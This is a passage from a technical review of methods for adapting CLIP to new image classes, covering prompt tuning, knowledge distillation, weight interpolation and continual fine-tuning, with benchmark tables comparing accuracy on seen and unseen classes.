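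To test the claim, they scored how much each channel contributes to correct classification. For one image and one channel, they multiplied the image's value by the value of the correct class's text embedding, set negative products to zero, and divided by the average of the same product over all classes. They then averaged over images. A high score means the channel helps separate the correct class from the others. On FGVCAircraft and EuroSAT, they compared CoOp with an "oracle", a model tuned on images of both seen and unseen classes. In CoOp, the vast majority of channels scored higher for seen classes than for unseen ones. In the oracle, the scores were about equal, and it was far more accurate than CoOp on unseen classes.

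This only weakly supports the explanation. The score measures how well a channel separates classes, so a model that is less accurate on unseen classes will tend to score lower on them whatever the cause. The oracle had trained on images of the unseen classes, so its success does not prove that CoOp destroyed anything. Comparing CoOp with zero-shot CLIP would show whether the channels separated unseen classes better before tuning, but the published comparison covers only CoOp, the oracle and the new method.

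That method, Decoupled Prompt Tuning (DePT), gives better evidence. Besides the usual matching of images with class names, it trains a second classification head for the seen classes. The head rescales and shifts each channel, using separate trained values for images and texts, and then applies an ordinary linear classifier. The loss gives this head a weight of 0.7 and the usual matching 0.3. When Zhang and colleagues trained CoOp with the extra head but ignored the head at test time, unseen accuracy rose from 69.77% to 71.82% and seen accuracy from 81.50% to 82.14%. Both versions made predictions with the same matching procedure, so the gain must come from a better prompt. Such a gain would be expected if the head takes over some of the fitting to seen classes. Training with the head alone made unseen accuracy drop sharply.

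At test time, DePT mixes the two heads' probabilities for images of seen classes, which raises CoOp's seen accuracy further, to 83.66%. For images of unseen classes it uses only the usual image-text matching, since the linear classifier has no outputs for those classes. The user must therefore know beforehand whether an image's class is seen or unseen, as is also required for restricted accuracy.

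Zhang and colleagues also added DePT to six other methods. Average accuracy rose every time on both seen classes, by 0.98 to 3.17 points, and unseen classes, by 0.42 to 2.23 points. The gains were smallest for PromptSRC, the strongest of the six.

### How small the unseen gain is

These are averages over the eleven datasets, under the usual half-and-half protocol with ViT-B/16:

| Method | Seen | Unseen | Harmonic mean | Unseen, compared with zero-shot |
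|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 | |
| KgCoOp | 80.73 | 73.6 | 77.0 | −0.6 |
| CoOp with DePT | 83.66 | 71.82 | 77.29 | −2.40 |
| MaPLe | 82.28 | 75.14 | 78.55 | +0.92 |
| PromptSRC | 84.26 | 76.10 | 79.97 | +1.88 |
| PromptSRC with DePT | 85.19 | 76.17 | 80.43 | +1.95 |

PromptSRC's harmonic mean is 8.27 points above that of zero-shot CLIP, mostly because of higher accuracy on seen classes. A model with PromptSRC's seen accuracy and zero-shot CLIP's unseen accuracy would have a harmonic mean of 78.92. The remaining gain of about one point comes from better recognition of unseen classes.

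Much of the small gain on unseen classes also comes from one dataset, EuroSAT, which has only five unseen classes, all of satellite images. MaPLe gained 9.18 points there but averaged a gain of only 0.1 on the other ten datasets, and it lost 5.34 on Flowers102. PromptSRC was steadier, gaining 9.85 points on EuroSAT and an average of 1.1 on the others, with a loss only on Flowers102. Satellite photographs look unlike most pictures on the web, so training on the five seen classes can probably teach the model something about such images that carries over to the five unseen ones.

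Results on EuroSAT also vary between runs. When Zhang and colleagues re-ran MaPLe for their DePT comparison, its unseen accuracy on EuroSAT was 66.73% instead of the published 73.23%, and its average over all datasets was 73.76%, below zero-shot CLIP. PromptSRC's average was closer to its published figure, at 75.75% against 76.10%. The evidence suggests that a well-designed penalty lets prompts learn the seen classes with little or no loss on the unseen ones. The evidence that it improves accuracy on unseen classes is weaker and depends on the dataset.

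### PromptKD uses a larger teacher and images of the unseen classes

PromptKD, at 86.96% on seen and 80.73% on unseen classes with a harmonic mean of 83.73, appears to break this pattern. But Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PromptKD*, gave the model resources that the other methods lack. They train a small model, the student, to copy a larger one, the teacher:

1. They train the teacher's prompts with PromptSRC on labelled images of the seen classes. The teacher is CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 version.
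2. They store the teacher's text embeddings for all classes, seen and unseen.
3. They show the whole training set, without labels, to the teacher and to a ViT-B/16 student. The student's image prompts, and a small network that fits its embeddings to the teacher's format, learn to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.
4. At test time, the student encodes the image and compares it with the teacher's stored text embeddings.

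PromptKD's unlabelled training set includes images of the unseen classes, so strictly speaking those classes are only unlabelled. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call their setting "transductive", the usual term for learning with access to unlabelled examples of the test classes. On EuroSAT the student trains on 13,500 images, while PromptSRC has 80 labelled ones. On ImageNet the numbers are about 1.28 million and 8,000.

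The teacher accounts for much of the score. The average of its published results over the eleven datasets is 87.9% on seen and 81.4% on unseen classes, less than a point above the student on each. A set of ImageNet experiments separates the teacher's size from its training. The students in it learned from 64 unlabelled images per class:

| Model | Image encoder | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
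| Zero-shot CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 72.43 | 68.14 |
| PromptSRC | ViT-B/16 | 77.60 | 70.73 |
| Teacher: zero-shot CLIP | ViT-L/14 | 79.18 | 74.03 |
| Student of the zero-shot teacher | ViT-B/16 | 76.53 | 72.58 |
| Teacher: PromptSRC | ViT-L/14 | 83.24 | 76.83 |
| Student of the PromptSRC teacher | ViT-B/16 | 79.27 | 73.39 |

The student trained by the zero-shot teacher used no labels, yet it beat PromptSRC by 1.85 points on unseen classes. Unlabelled images are of limited use without a strong teacher, however. When the student learned from a teacher smaller than itself, with a ViT-B/32 encoder, it reached a harmonic mean of 71.87, above zero-shot CLIP's 70.22 but below PromptSRC's 74.01.

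PromptKD is most fairly compared with other methods that learn from unlabelled images, and Li and colleagues compare several on Flowers102. LaFTer, which uses no labels, scored 82.91% on the unseen classes, slightly more than PromptKD's 82.62%. PromptKD leads overall because of the seen classes, for which its teacher had labels. It scored 99.42% on them, compared with LaFTer's 79.49%. GRIP, which combines a few labels with unlabelled images, scored 97.83% on the seen classes and 80.87% on the unseen classes.

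Later methods change the teacher. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization of Learned Prompts via Unsupervised Knowledge Distillation* (2024) introduces KDPL, which skips the teacher's labelled training and so needs no labels at any stage. *The Professor* (Algadhi, Alzuhair and colleagues, 2026) adds a second large teacher, a zero-shot EVA-CLIP model. The harmonic mean rose by 0.16 points on Caltech101, 0.62 on UCF101 and 5.78 on EuroSAT.

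### Attribute words and other outside knowledge

A user can also add knowledge through text. *Advancing Textual Prompt Learning with Anchored Attributes* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with PromptKD, introduces ATPrompt. This method inserts fixed attribute words between the learned vectors, so a prompt for ImageNet contains "color" and "shape" before the class name. The idea is that people make sense of unfamiliar things by their attributes, so a prompt built around attributes will suit unseen classes.

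ChatGPT-4o describes the seen classes in each dataset, then proposes five attributes. ATPrompt learns a weight for each of the 31 possible combinations in a short training run and keeps the one with the highest weight. It selected "playfulness" and "energy" for pets, "flavor" and "preparation" for food, and only "luxury" for cars.

The published gain is largest for CoOp, whose accuracy on unseen classes rises from 63.22% to 68.04% while its accuracy on seen classes does not change. On unseen classes, MaPLe gains 0.62 points and PromptKD gains 1.09. Most of PromptKD's gain comes from EuroSAT, where its unseen accuracy rises from 82.08% to 92.07%.

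Li and colleagues ran a control experiment that casts doubt on the explanation, replacing the selected attributes with words unrelated to most of the datasets. "Football" and "sport" gave 67.14% on unseen classes, and "plane" and "engines" gave 66.22%, so irrelevant words produced between three and four of the 4.8 points. The fixed words seem to help mainly because training cannot change them, and their meaning adds a point or two. Even the 4.8-point gain is uncertain, since Yao and colleagues measured 67.99% for plain CoOp in their own run, almost the same as CoOp with ATPrompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ATPrompt alone does not match methods that penalise drift.

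Other methods ask a language model about each class separately. *Multi-modal Attribute Prompting for Vision-Language Models* (2024) asks which visual features distinguish the class in an image and adds the answers to the prompt. *Tree of Attributes Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) arranges such descriptions in a hierarchy. ArGue (2024), which also uses generated attributes, averages 83.69% on seen classes and 78.07% on unseen classes. Its unseen average is 1.97 points higher than PromptSRC's, and about two-thirds of that lead comes from EuroSAT, where ArGue scores 88.24% on unseen classes. *AttriPrompt* (2025) instead takes its attribute information from the middle layers of CLIP's own image encoder and adds a penalty against overfitting.

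Help from a language model requires only the names of the unseen classes, which any user of CLIP must supply anyway. PromptKD requires photographs of those classes, which the owner of a camera trap does not have for species the camera has not yet recorded. PromptKD's 80.73% is therefore not a realistic guide to unseen accuracy on this benchmark for that owner, while PromptSRC's 76.10% and ArGue's 78.07% are.

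## WiSE-FT, PAINT and ZSCL: full fine-tuning and accuracy on other label sets

Unlike prompt learning, full fine-tuning changes every weight of the image encoder, and sometimes those of the text encoder, so it can alter the embedding of any picture, even one unlike the training images. Fine-tuning CLIP on car models, for example, may make it worse at recognising food or flowers. Researchers usually measure this loss by testing the fine-tuned model on whole datasets it was not trained on. Each test uses that dataset's own label set, so the result is a restricted accuracy.

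### The text encoder as a fixed classifier

Standard fine-tuning adds a trainable layer that limits the classifier to the training classes. Training moves each image's embedding towards the layer's vector for its class, and nothing keeps it close to the text embeddings of other words. If the user later removes the layer and classifies with text embeddings of class names again, the image encoder may no longer match them.

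CLIPood avoids this by keeping the frozen text embeddings as the classifier, which Shu and colleagues found more accurate than a trainable layer on most parts of OfficeHome, a dataset of the same everyday objects in four visual styles. Freezing the classifier doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on the new task. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) compared frozen and trainable classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), EuroSAT and SUN397 and found a negligible difference in accuracy. Freezing also makes training faster, because the text encoder runs only once per task.

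CLIPood adds two refinements. The first raises the similarity score of each wrong class c during training by 0.3 × (1 − cos(w(y), w(c))), where y is the correct class. The correct class therefore has to outscore unrelated classes by a wider margin than closely related ones, which helps to preserve the relations between classes that CLIP learned in pretraining.

The other refinement is a running average of the model's weights over all training steps, which counts the models near the start and end of training most. PromptSRC's averaging favours the middle epochs, but its prompts mostly start from random values, whereas CLIPood starts from CLIP itself, which is worth keeping.

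On the eleven-dataset suite, CLIPood reached 83.9% on seen classes and 74.5% on unseen ones, where zero-shot CLIP scored 74.2%. Shu and colleagues also measured joint accuracy on OfficeHome and the larger DomainNet. They trained on half the classes, left out one visual style, and tested on pictures in that style with all the class names in one label set. CLIPood beat zero-shot CLIP on every style, including DomainNet's paintings, where it scored 70.6% against 66.2%.

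### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

CLIPood's averaging builds on a simpler recipe, weight interpolation, which uses only the two ends of training:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_pretrained + α · θ_fine-tuned

The formula applies to each weight separately. The result is the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. The averaged model is as large and as fast as either, and a user can try many values of α without retraining. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for CLIP as WiSE-FT, short for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning". Later researchers have applied related ideas to learned prompts.

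Weight averaging can work for a reason that is easiest to see when fine-tuning has changed only the linear classifier, because averaging the weights is then exactly the same as averaging the two models' logits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the zero-shot model gives the correct class a logit of 26 and a rival class 22, while the fine-tuned model gives them 24 and 25. The averages at α = 0.5 are 25 and 23.5, so the combined model answers correctly. When the two models disagree, the combined model follows the more confident one. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between a model's two highest outputs. The fine-tuned classifier was more confident on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the zero-shot one on unusual pictures, so the combined model tended to follow whichever was more accurate on that kind of image.

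This argument no longer holds when fine-tuning changes every layer, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a network no better than guessing. But a fine-tuned model starts from the pretrained one, and earlier work had found that accuracy often stays high along the straight line in weight space between models with a shared starting point. Wortsman and colleagues observed the same for CLIP. On ImageNet and five related test sets, the averaged model at every α was at least as accurate as the same weighted average of the two models' accuracies, and at some α it beat both models. Why accuracy stays high along this line remains an open question.

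### WiSE-FT: new image styles, same classes

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's largest model on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet and five variants. These contain newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2); paintings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R); sketches; household objects seen from odd angles (ObjectNet); and photographs that an older network had misclassified (ImageNet-A).

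| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Only a linear classifier trained | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| All weights trained | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT on all weights, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Full fine-tuning gained 9.6 points on ImageNet and lost 4.8 on the variants. Averaging turned the loss into a gain of 3.5 points and also raised ImageNet accuracy slightly.

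The variants contain new kinds of images but no new classes, so the table doesn't measure accuracy on unseen classes. Wortsman and colleagues trained the classifier as well as the encoder, which ties the finished model to ImageNet's label set.

One WiSE-FT finding does carry over to other label sets, namely that accuracy on the fine-tuning task is a poor guide to what a model has lost elsewhere. Two learning rates a factor of ten apart gave ImageNet accuracies that differed by 0.3 points, but accuracy on the ImageNet variants differed by up to 8 points. None of early stopping, a lower learning rate or a penalty on distance from the original weights gave a better trade-off between the two accuracies than weight averaging.

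### PAINT: a new task against the old ones

Ilharco and colleagues applied weight interpolation to the question of other label sets. Their method, PAINT, has these steps:

1. Fine-tune the image encoder on a new task, with frozen text embeddings as the classifier.
2. Average the weights before and after, for a range of values of α.
3. Keep the α with the best average accuracy on held-out images from the new task and from a task that CLIP already handles well, normally ImageNet.

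The PAINT paper tests the method on nine new tasks where zero-shot CLIP was more than ten percentage points less accurate than a linear classifier trained on its features. The tasks included recognizing car models, textures, satellite images, traffic signs, and digits. With the ViT-L/14 encoder, PAINT raised accuracy on each task by 15 to 60 points, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point.

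Plotting new-task accuracy against old-task accuracy as α varies gives a curve. At first, new-task accuracy rises while old-task accuracy hardly moves, and a good value of α lies on this stretch. Early stopping and changes to the learning rate give much the same curve, but each point then requires another training run. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier data, did slightly better than interpolation on MNIST and EuroSAT and worse on SUN397. It needs some of the pretraining data, which OpenAI has not released, so Ilharco and colleagues tested it on an open reproduction of CLIP.

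Ilharco and colleagues compared the patched model with a pair of specialists, one chosen for the new task and the other for the old one, and found that the accuracy gap narrowed as the encoder grew. The gap was larger for ResNet encoders than for transformers of similar size. Fine-tuning changed the direction of a large model's weights less than a small one's, which suggests that a large model's weights need to change less to fit new data.

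Model size mattered even more when the model learned the nine tasks one after another. Ilharco and colleagues measured combined accuracy, the mean of ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the nine tasks. Without weight averaging, the small ViT-B/32 ended 4.6 points below the original model, but with averaging after each task it ended 11 points above. Training on all nine datasets at once worked best, and a single ViT-L/14 trained this way came within 0.5 points of using a separate specialist model for each task.

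ImageNet served both to choose α and to measure the loss in accuracy. Choosing α with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food101 or STL-10 instead made little difference, but all five datasets contain ordinary photographs that CLIP already recognises well. These results are therefore weak evidence about the loss on a second specialised task, such as classifying plant diseases or X-rays.

### Unseen classes from the same dataset

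PAINT also produced some of the clearest gains on unseen classes. Ilharco and colleagues randomly split the classes of each of the nine datasets in half, applied PAINT to one half, and measured restricted accuracy on the other. Accuracy rose on every dataset, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. It went from 79.9% to 87.2% on the unseen half of EuroSAT and from 72.8% to 88.9% on that of SVHN (house numbers), but rose only 0.8 points on that of RESISC45, another set of aerial images.

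Most prompt methods gained far less on unseen classes, but PAINT also used a larger encoder and the full training sets, which for EuroSAT means thousands of images per class instead of 16. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the averaging. The accuracies are also restricted, whereas later tests on VTAB put both groups in one label set.

Training on one dataset can also raise accuracy on another. Training on SVHN raised accuracy on MNIST from 76.4% to 93.2%, which is unsurprising because both contain the ten digits. Training on MNIST also raised accuracy by 3.1 points on FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes and shares no classes with MNIST. Accuracy fell in only one of eight such pairs, by 1.3 points on RESISC45 after training on EuroSAT.

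Ilharco and colleagues trained the model on computer-generated scenes with 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects and tested it on scenes with 3, 7 or 10. Accuracy on these unseen numbers rose from 59% to over 99%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than half a point. Classes that differ only in number are unusually favourable for this kind of generalisation, because a model that has learned to count needs little more than the meaning of the new numeral.

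### ZSCL: eleven datasets in a row

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, measured how much CLIP forgets as it is fine-tuned on one task after another. They fine-tuned the ViT-B/16 version on eleven datasets in alphabetical order, from Aircraft to SUN397, with 1,201 classes in total. All of a dataset's classes were unseen until the model was fine-tuned on it, so accuracy on that dataset before then shows how much of CLIP's zero-shot ability remained.

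Their method, ZSCL, adds a reminder of the original model to every training step:

1. It takes a batch of reference images, drawn from 100,000 ImageNet photographs, and a set of sentences from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images. The images need no labels and need not match the sentences.
2. The original CLIP and the model in training each compute probabilities from the similarity of every image to every sentence.
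3. A penalty pushes the new model's probabilities towards those of the original, both from images to sentences and from sentences to images.

The loss is L = L_ce + λ · (L_img + L_txt), where L_img and L_txt are the two penalties. ZSCL also penalises changes to the weights and keeps a running average of them. This average counts all sampled models equally, unlike CLIPood's.

| Training | Datasets not yet trained on | All eleven, at the end |
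|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot CLIP) | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.6 | 77.3 |
| WiSE-FT | 52.3 | 77.7 |
| Reference images and sentences | 58.9 | 83.8 |
| The same, with weight averaging | 62.2 | 84.5 |
| Full ZSCL | 68.1 | 83.6 |

Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on datasets not yet used for training by 24.8 points, and ZSCL cut the loss to 1.3. The loss varied considerably between datasets. Accuracy on Stanford Cars, the tenth dataset in the sequence, averaged 20.5% over the earlier stages of plain fine-tuning, against 64.7% for zero-shot CLIP and 60.1% with ZSCL. Results were similar when the datasets were in a random order, with a loss of 18.8 points for plain fine-tuning and 1.2 for ZSCL.

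Fine-tuning a separate copy of CLIP on each dataset gives an average accuracy of 89.2%, about 5.6 points more than the single ZSCL model reaches at the end of training. ZSCL's penalty on the weights accounts for a little of this gap, since it lowered final accuracy by 0.9 points while raising accuracy on future datasets from 62.2% to 68.1%.

Zheng and colleagues tested which properties of the reference data matter, using the image and sentence penalties alone. The variety of the reference photographs mattered more than their number. Accuracy on future datasets fell from 56.8% to 56.3% with 1,000 photographs instead of 100,000, but to 53.1% with photographs of a single class. Sentences made of random words gave 58.7%, better than ImageNet class names. Images from Conceptual Captions worked as well as those from ImageNet, so the benefit of the reference photographs is unlikely to come only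 from ImageNet's overlap with test classes such as dogs, cars and food.

Using the original CLIP as the model to imitate also proved important. Older methods for learning tasks in sequence imitate the model as it stood after the previous task. This gave only 53.9%, presumably because each small drift then becomes part of the next target.

### How much depends on the training settings

Fine-tuning on a single dataset can lower accuracy on other label sets more than fine-tuning on ZSCL's whole sequence. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned several CLIP models with the ViT-B/32 encoder on Stanford Cars, keeping the text embeddings as the classifier, and tested them on ImageNet. OpenAI's model fell from about 60% to 5.7%. A model pretrained on LAION-2B, an open collection of two billion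 image-text pairs, fell from 66.6% to 6.8%. A model pretrained on only 100 million pairs fell from 52.5% to 43.9%, so it had the lowest accuracy of the three before fine-tuning and by far the highest afterwards.

Much of this collapse comes from the training settings. Hwang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a learning rate of 0.001, which is common for ImageNet classifiers, whereas work on CLIP mostly uses the AdamW optimiser at around 0.00001. They compared the two settings on eight variants of ImageNet, training on one and testing on the others. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy on the other variants fell by an average of 31.2 points with SGD and 0.9 points with AdamW at the lower rate. AdamW at 0.001 did worse than either. This comparison doesn't include Cars, but in PAINT's experiments on Cars, a larger model lost less than a point on ImageNet after it was fine-tuned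 with AdamW at 0.00001 and averaged with its original weights.

Weight averaging recovers only part of the lost accuracy when fine-tuning has been this harsh. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 to users who know nothing about their future data. When Hwang and colleagues tried that value on an OpenAI model that had already learned ImageNet's classes, it reduced the average loss from 38.0 points to 18.1. Lowering the fine-tuned weights' share to 0.1 reduced the loss to 1.6, but they found this value by searching on the test data, which an ordinary user cannot do.

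FLYP also did not prevent the collapse. It trains both encoders with CLIP's original contrastive loss on images paired with sentences made from their class names. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16 under the harsh setting, it lost 30.9 points, compared with 31.2 for plain fine-tuning.

### Eighty satellite images and ImageNet

Freezing the encoders is no protection if the user keeps a prompt trained for one dataset and applies it to another. Liu, Li and Yu (2024), in *Fully Fine-tuned CLIP Models are Efficient Few-Shot Learners*, trained several methods on the 80 labelled pictures of EuroSAT's seen half. They then measured accuracy on each half of ImageNet's classes, all of which were unseen in this training:

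| Method | ImageNet, first half | ImageNet, second half |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 72.43 | 68.14 |
| CoOp | 51.81 | 49.69 |
| CoCoOp | 60.51 | 58.66 |
| MaPLe | 40.43 | 45.80 |
| CLIP-CITE | 72.29 | 68.38 |

CLIP-CITE trains both encoders in full. Its loss combines cross-entropy, a contrastive term similar to FLYP's that treats all images of a class as matches for the class name, and a penalty for departing from the original CLIP's probabilities. After training, it averages the old and new weights of both encoders with α = 0.5. For each of the ten datasets it was trained on, its ImageNet accuracy was at most half a point below the zero-shot model's.

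Liu and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning spreads new knowledge over all the weights, while prompt learning concentrates it in a few vectors that then suit only the new task. Their experiment cannot settle this, because CLIP-CITE uses a penalty and weight averaging, the three prompt methods use neither, and PromptSRC, which does use a penalty, is not in the comparison. Prompts also have the advantage that a user can recover the original CLIP exactly by deleting the learned vectors, though this helps only if they know which images belong to the new task.

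When trained on half of each dataset's classes, CLIP-CITE averaged 85.48% on seen and 77.08% on unseen classes over the eleven datasets, both about one percentage point above PromptSRC. So with 16 images per class and similar safeguards, full fine-tuning can match prompt learning on its standard benchmark.

### Retrieval without class names

*Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the same trade-off in image retrieval, where the model is given a photograph and has to find others of the same class in a large collection. The test classes are unseen, but the model needs no label set because it compares images only with each other. The experiments used SigLIP and TIPS, two newer image-text models.

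In one experiment, they fine-tuned SigLIP's image encoder on photos of products sold online and tracked retrieval both for unseen products and for dishes in Food2k, a food dataset not used in training. With little or no regularization, retrieval of unseen products improved quickly, then declined as the model overfitted. A moderate penalty on the distance from the original weights stopped that decline but did not protect food retrieval. A penalty on changes to the embeddings of unrelated ImageNet pictures did protect it, but slowed progress on products.

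They therefore combine the two penalties. In ZSCL, too, the weight penalty helped when added to the reference images. However, Ypsilantis and colleagues penalise the distance between old and new embeddings, whereas ZSCL penalises changes in probabilities. When Zheng and colleagues tried a penalty of the first kind, accuracy on future datasets was 47.6%, against 56.8% for the penalty on probabilities. The studies differ in model, task and test, so the better choice may depend on whether the user needs to classify images by class name afterwards. Ypsilantis and colleagues report that their encoder stayed matched to the text encoder, even though training involved no text.

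They tune the strength of both penalties on two validation sets, one from the new domain and one from a held-out part of ImageNet. Tuning on the new domain alone would favour the model that adapts most, even if it had forgotten a lot. Choosing α in weight interpolation raises the same problem, and PAINT also uses a second validation set to address it. The camera-trap owner with pictures from only one site would need to get this second set from elsewhere.

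## Holistic Transfer: fine-tuning CLIP on half the classes of VTAB datasets

Most tests of full fine-tuning report restricted accuracy. But a camera trap may photograph any species after its model is fine-tuned, so the model must choose among all the species names every time. Tu and colleagues call this problem Holistic Transfer. When they fine-tuned CLIP on half the classes of nine VTAB datasets, its accuracy over all classes rose from 52.8% to 60.3%, but its accuracy on the unseen classes fell from 52.3% to 34.8%.

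### Partial training data and a full test

Holistic Transfer starts from a pretrained model that already recognises every class in the test. The user has labelled images from a new setting, such as a new camera site or drawing style, but only for some of the classes. The test images come from the same new setting and cover all the classes, and the model chooses among all the classes for each image. The user has no access to the pretraining data, as is normal with CLIP.

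The problem is solvable only if the new setting changes seen and unseen classes in much the same way. For example, if all the pictures from a site are dark and grainy, pictures of deer can help a model recognise foxes there. The aim is to improve the model on the seen classes without making it worse on the unseen ones.

Researchers in related fields test easier versions of this problem. In domain adaptation, which moves a model from one kind of image to another, they usually assume that they have training images of every class. The WiSE-FT tests changed the style of the images but kept the same classes.

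### Plain fine-tuning on nine datasets

Tu and colleagues used the nine VTAB datasets whose classes have names in ordinary language. They turned CLIP's small ViT-B/32 version into a conventional classifier, with its last layer initialized to the text embeddings of the class names. For each dataset, they picked about half the classes at random and trained on images of those classes for 20 epochs. The training sets ranged from 510 images for Flowers102 to 37,542 for SUN397. They report joint accuracies.

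Mai and colleagues later repeated the experiment on eight of the datasets and also reported accuracy on the seen classes. The table combines the two sets of results and gives accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Seen classes | Unseen classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 88.0 → 97.2 | 70.5 → 69.1 | 78.7 → 82.3 |
| CIFAR100 (objects) | 65.9 → 89.2 | 62.4 → 42.7 | 64.2 → 65.9 |
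| DTD (textures) | 39.1 → 76.0 | 47.0 → 15.8 | 43.1 → 45.3 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 43.1 → 98.9 | 20.3 → 1.2 | 32.2 → 52.2 |
| Pets | 79.0 → 93.8 | 88.7 → 75.8 | 84.1 → 84.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | not reported | 11.3 → 0.2 | 8.8 → 39.8 |
| Average of all nine | not reported | 52.3 → 34.8 | 52.8 → 60.3 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy over all classes and lowered accuracy on unseen classes in all nine datasets. The most extreme case was EuroSAT, where the fine-tuned model scored 52.2% overall. About 52% of the test images belong to seen classes, so a model that classified all of those correctly and never predicted an unseen class would score about 52%. The fine-tuned model classified the five seen types of land use almost perfectly but no longer recognised the other five.

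EuroSAT and SVHN also account for about three-quarters of the average gain. On the other seven datasets, overall accuracy rose by only 2.3 points on average, and accuracy on unseen classes fell by 18.1 points.

In the repeat on eight datasets, fine-tuning raised average accuracy on seen classes from 59.3% to 86.4% and lowered it on unseen classes from 57.4% to 39.1%. Overall accuracy rose from 58.3% to 62.8%, but the harmonic mean of the seen and unseen averages fell from 58.3% to 53.8%.

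Datasets with larger gains in seen accuracy mostly had larger losses in unseen accuracy. On Caltech101, seen accuracy rose 9 points and unseen accuracy fell 1. The changes were 15 and 13 points on Pets, 23 and 20 on CIFAR100, and 37 and 31 on DTD. EuroSAT is an exception only because CLIP's unseen accuracy there was at most 20% before fine-tuning, which limited how far it could fall. A likely reason for the pattern is that when CLIP already recognises a dataset's seen classes well, the training loss is small and training changes the weights less. Eight datasets are too few to establish the pattern, but it suggests that users can expect the largest losses in unseen accuracy on the tasks where fine-tuning seems most worthwhile.

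### Five remedies

Fine-tuning on some of the classes adapts a model to how images look in the new setting, which is useful for every class. It also biases the model toward predicting the seen classes, even though unseen classes appear at test time. Tu and colleagues looked for ways to keep the adaptation and suppress the bias.

Holistic Transfer first tried updating only the normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values and seem to hold much of the information about image style. This did little harm but helped little, raising overall accuracy by less than half a point on the drawings and photographs of the Office-Home dataset. The paper then turned to changes in how the whole network trains.

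The simplest remedy is to freeze the classifier, as PAINT and CLIPood do, so that training cannot lower the scores of unseen classes by changing their vectors. However, the image encoder can still move every image's embedding towards the seen classes, and Mai and colleagues dispute whether freezing is a good idea.

Distillation, which PromptKD and ZSCL also use, can protect the unseen classes more specifically. For each training image, the original and the fine-tuned model both produce logits for the unseen classes. A softmax over these classes alone turns each set of logits into probabilities, and the loss gains a term for the difference between the two distributions:

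L_distill = KL(original's probabilities ‖ fine-tuned model's probabilities)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which PromptSRC also uses. Tu and colleagues leave the seen classes out of this term because the true labels provide better supervision for those classes than the original model does.

This distillation penalty preserves the order and spacing of the unseen classes' logits, but it does not stop them from all falling by the same amount. Suppose the original model gives three unseen classes logits of 26, 24 and 22, and the fine-tuned model gives them 21, 19 and 17. The softmax over these three classes is the same for both models, so the penalty is zero, although each logit is now five points lower and the unseen classes will probably score below a seen class.

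The rank penalty addresses a change in the embeddings. Tu and colleagues noticed that after fine-tuning on part of the classes, the image embeddings varied along only a few directions, as if the network had discarded any distinction that the seen classes did not need. For each batch of N images with embeddings z_n and average embedding z̄, they compute the covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σ (z_n − z̄)(z_n − z̄)ᵀ

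and penalise the squared length of the diagonal of CᵀC. For a given total amount of variation, this quantity is smallest when the variation is spread evenly over all directions and grows when a few directions dominate.

The main new method is Leave-Out Local SGD, or LOLSGD, which adds a round of averaging to ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

1. It makes ten copies of the current model.
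2. For each copy it leaves out three seen classes at random and trains on images of the remaining ones for a tenth of an epoch.
3. It measures how far each copy's weights have moved from the starting point.
4. It averages the ten movements, shifts the model by a multiple of that average and starts again from the new weights.

Because each copy trains for only a tenth of an epoch, the total number of training steps is about the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. The ten copies see the same style of image but different sets of classes, so averaging should strengthen what they learn about the style and cancel their biases towards particular classes.

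However, none of the ten copies is trained on images of the unseen classes, so they all share a bias towards the seen classes that averaging cannot cancel. Tu and colleagues support their explanation with a test on Office-Home, where plain fine-tuning reached higher seen accuracy than a model trained on every class, which they interpret as a sign of this bias. LOLSGD's seen accuracy stayed below that of the model trained on every class. This is consistent with a smaller bias, but it could also mean that LOLSGD simply learned less.

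The last remedy, used after training, is to run both the original and the fine-tuned model on each image and average their probabilities with equal weight. Unlike weight interpolation, this doubles the computation needed to classify an image.

### VTAB and Office-Home compared

Office-Home has 65 classes, and its four styles are art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. The model there was not CLIP but a ResNet-50, an older type of image network. Tu and colleagues trained it on all 65 classes in one style, fine-tuned it on 30 classes in another and tested it on all 65 in the new style, for six pairs of styles. All the rows from "Classifier frozen" to the last remedy in this table use a frozen classifier:

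| Method | VTAB, all | VTAB, unseen | Office-Home, all | Office-Home, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.8 | 52.3 | 63.90 | 65.65 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.3 | 34.8 | 53.50 | 22.36 |
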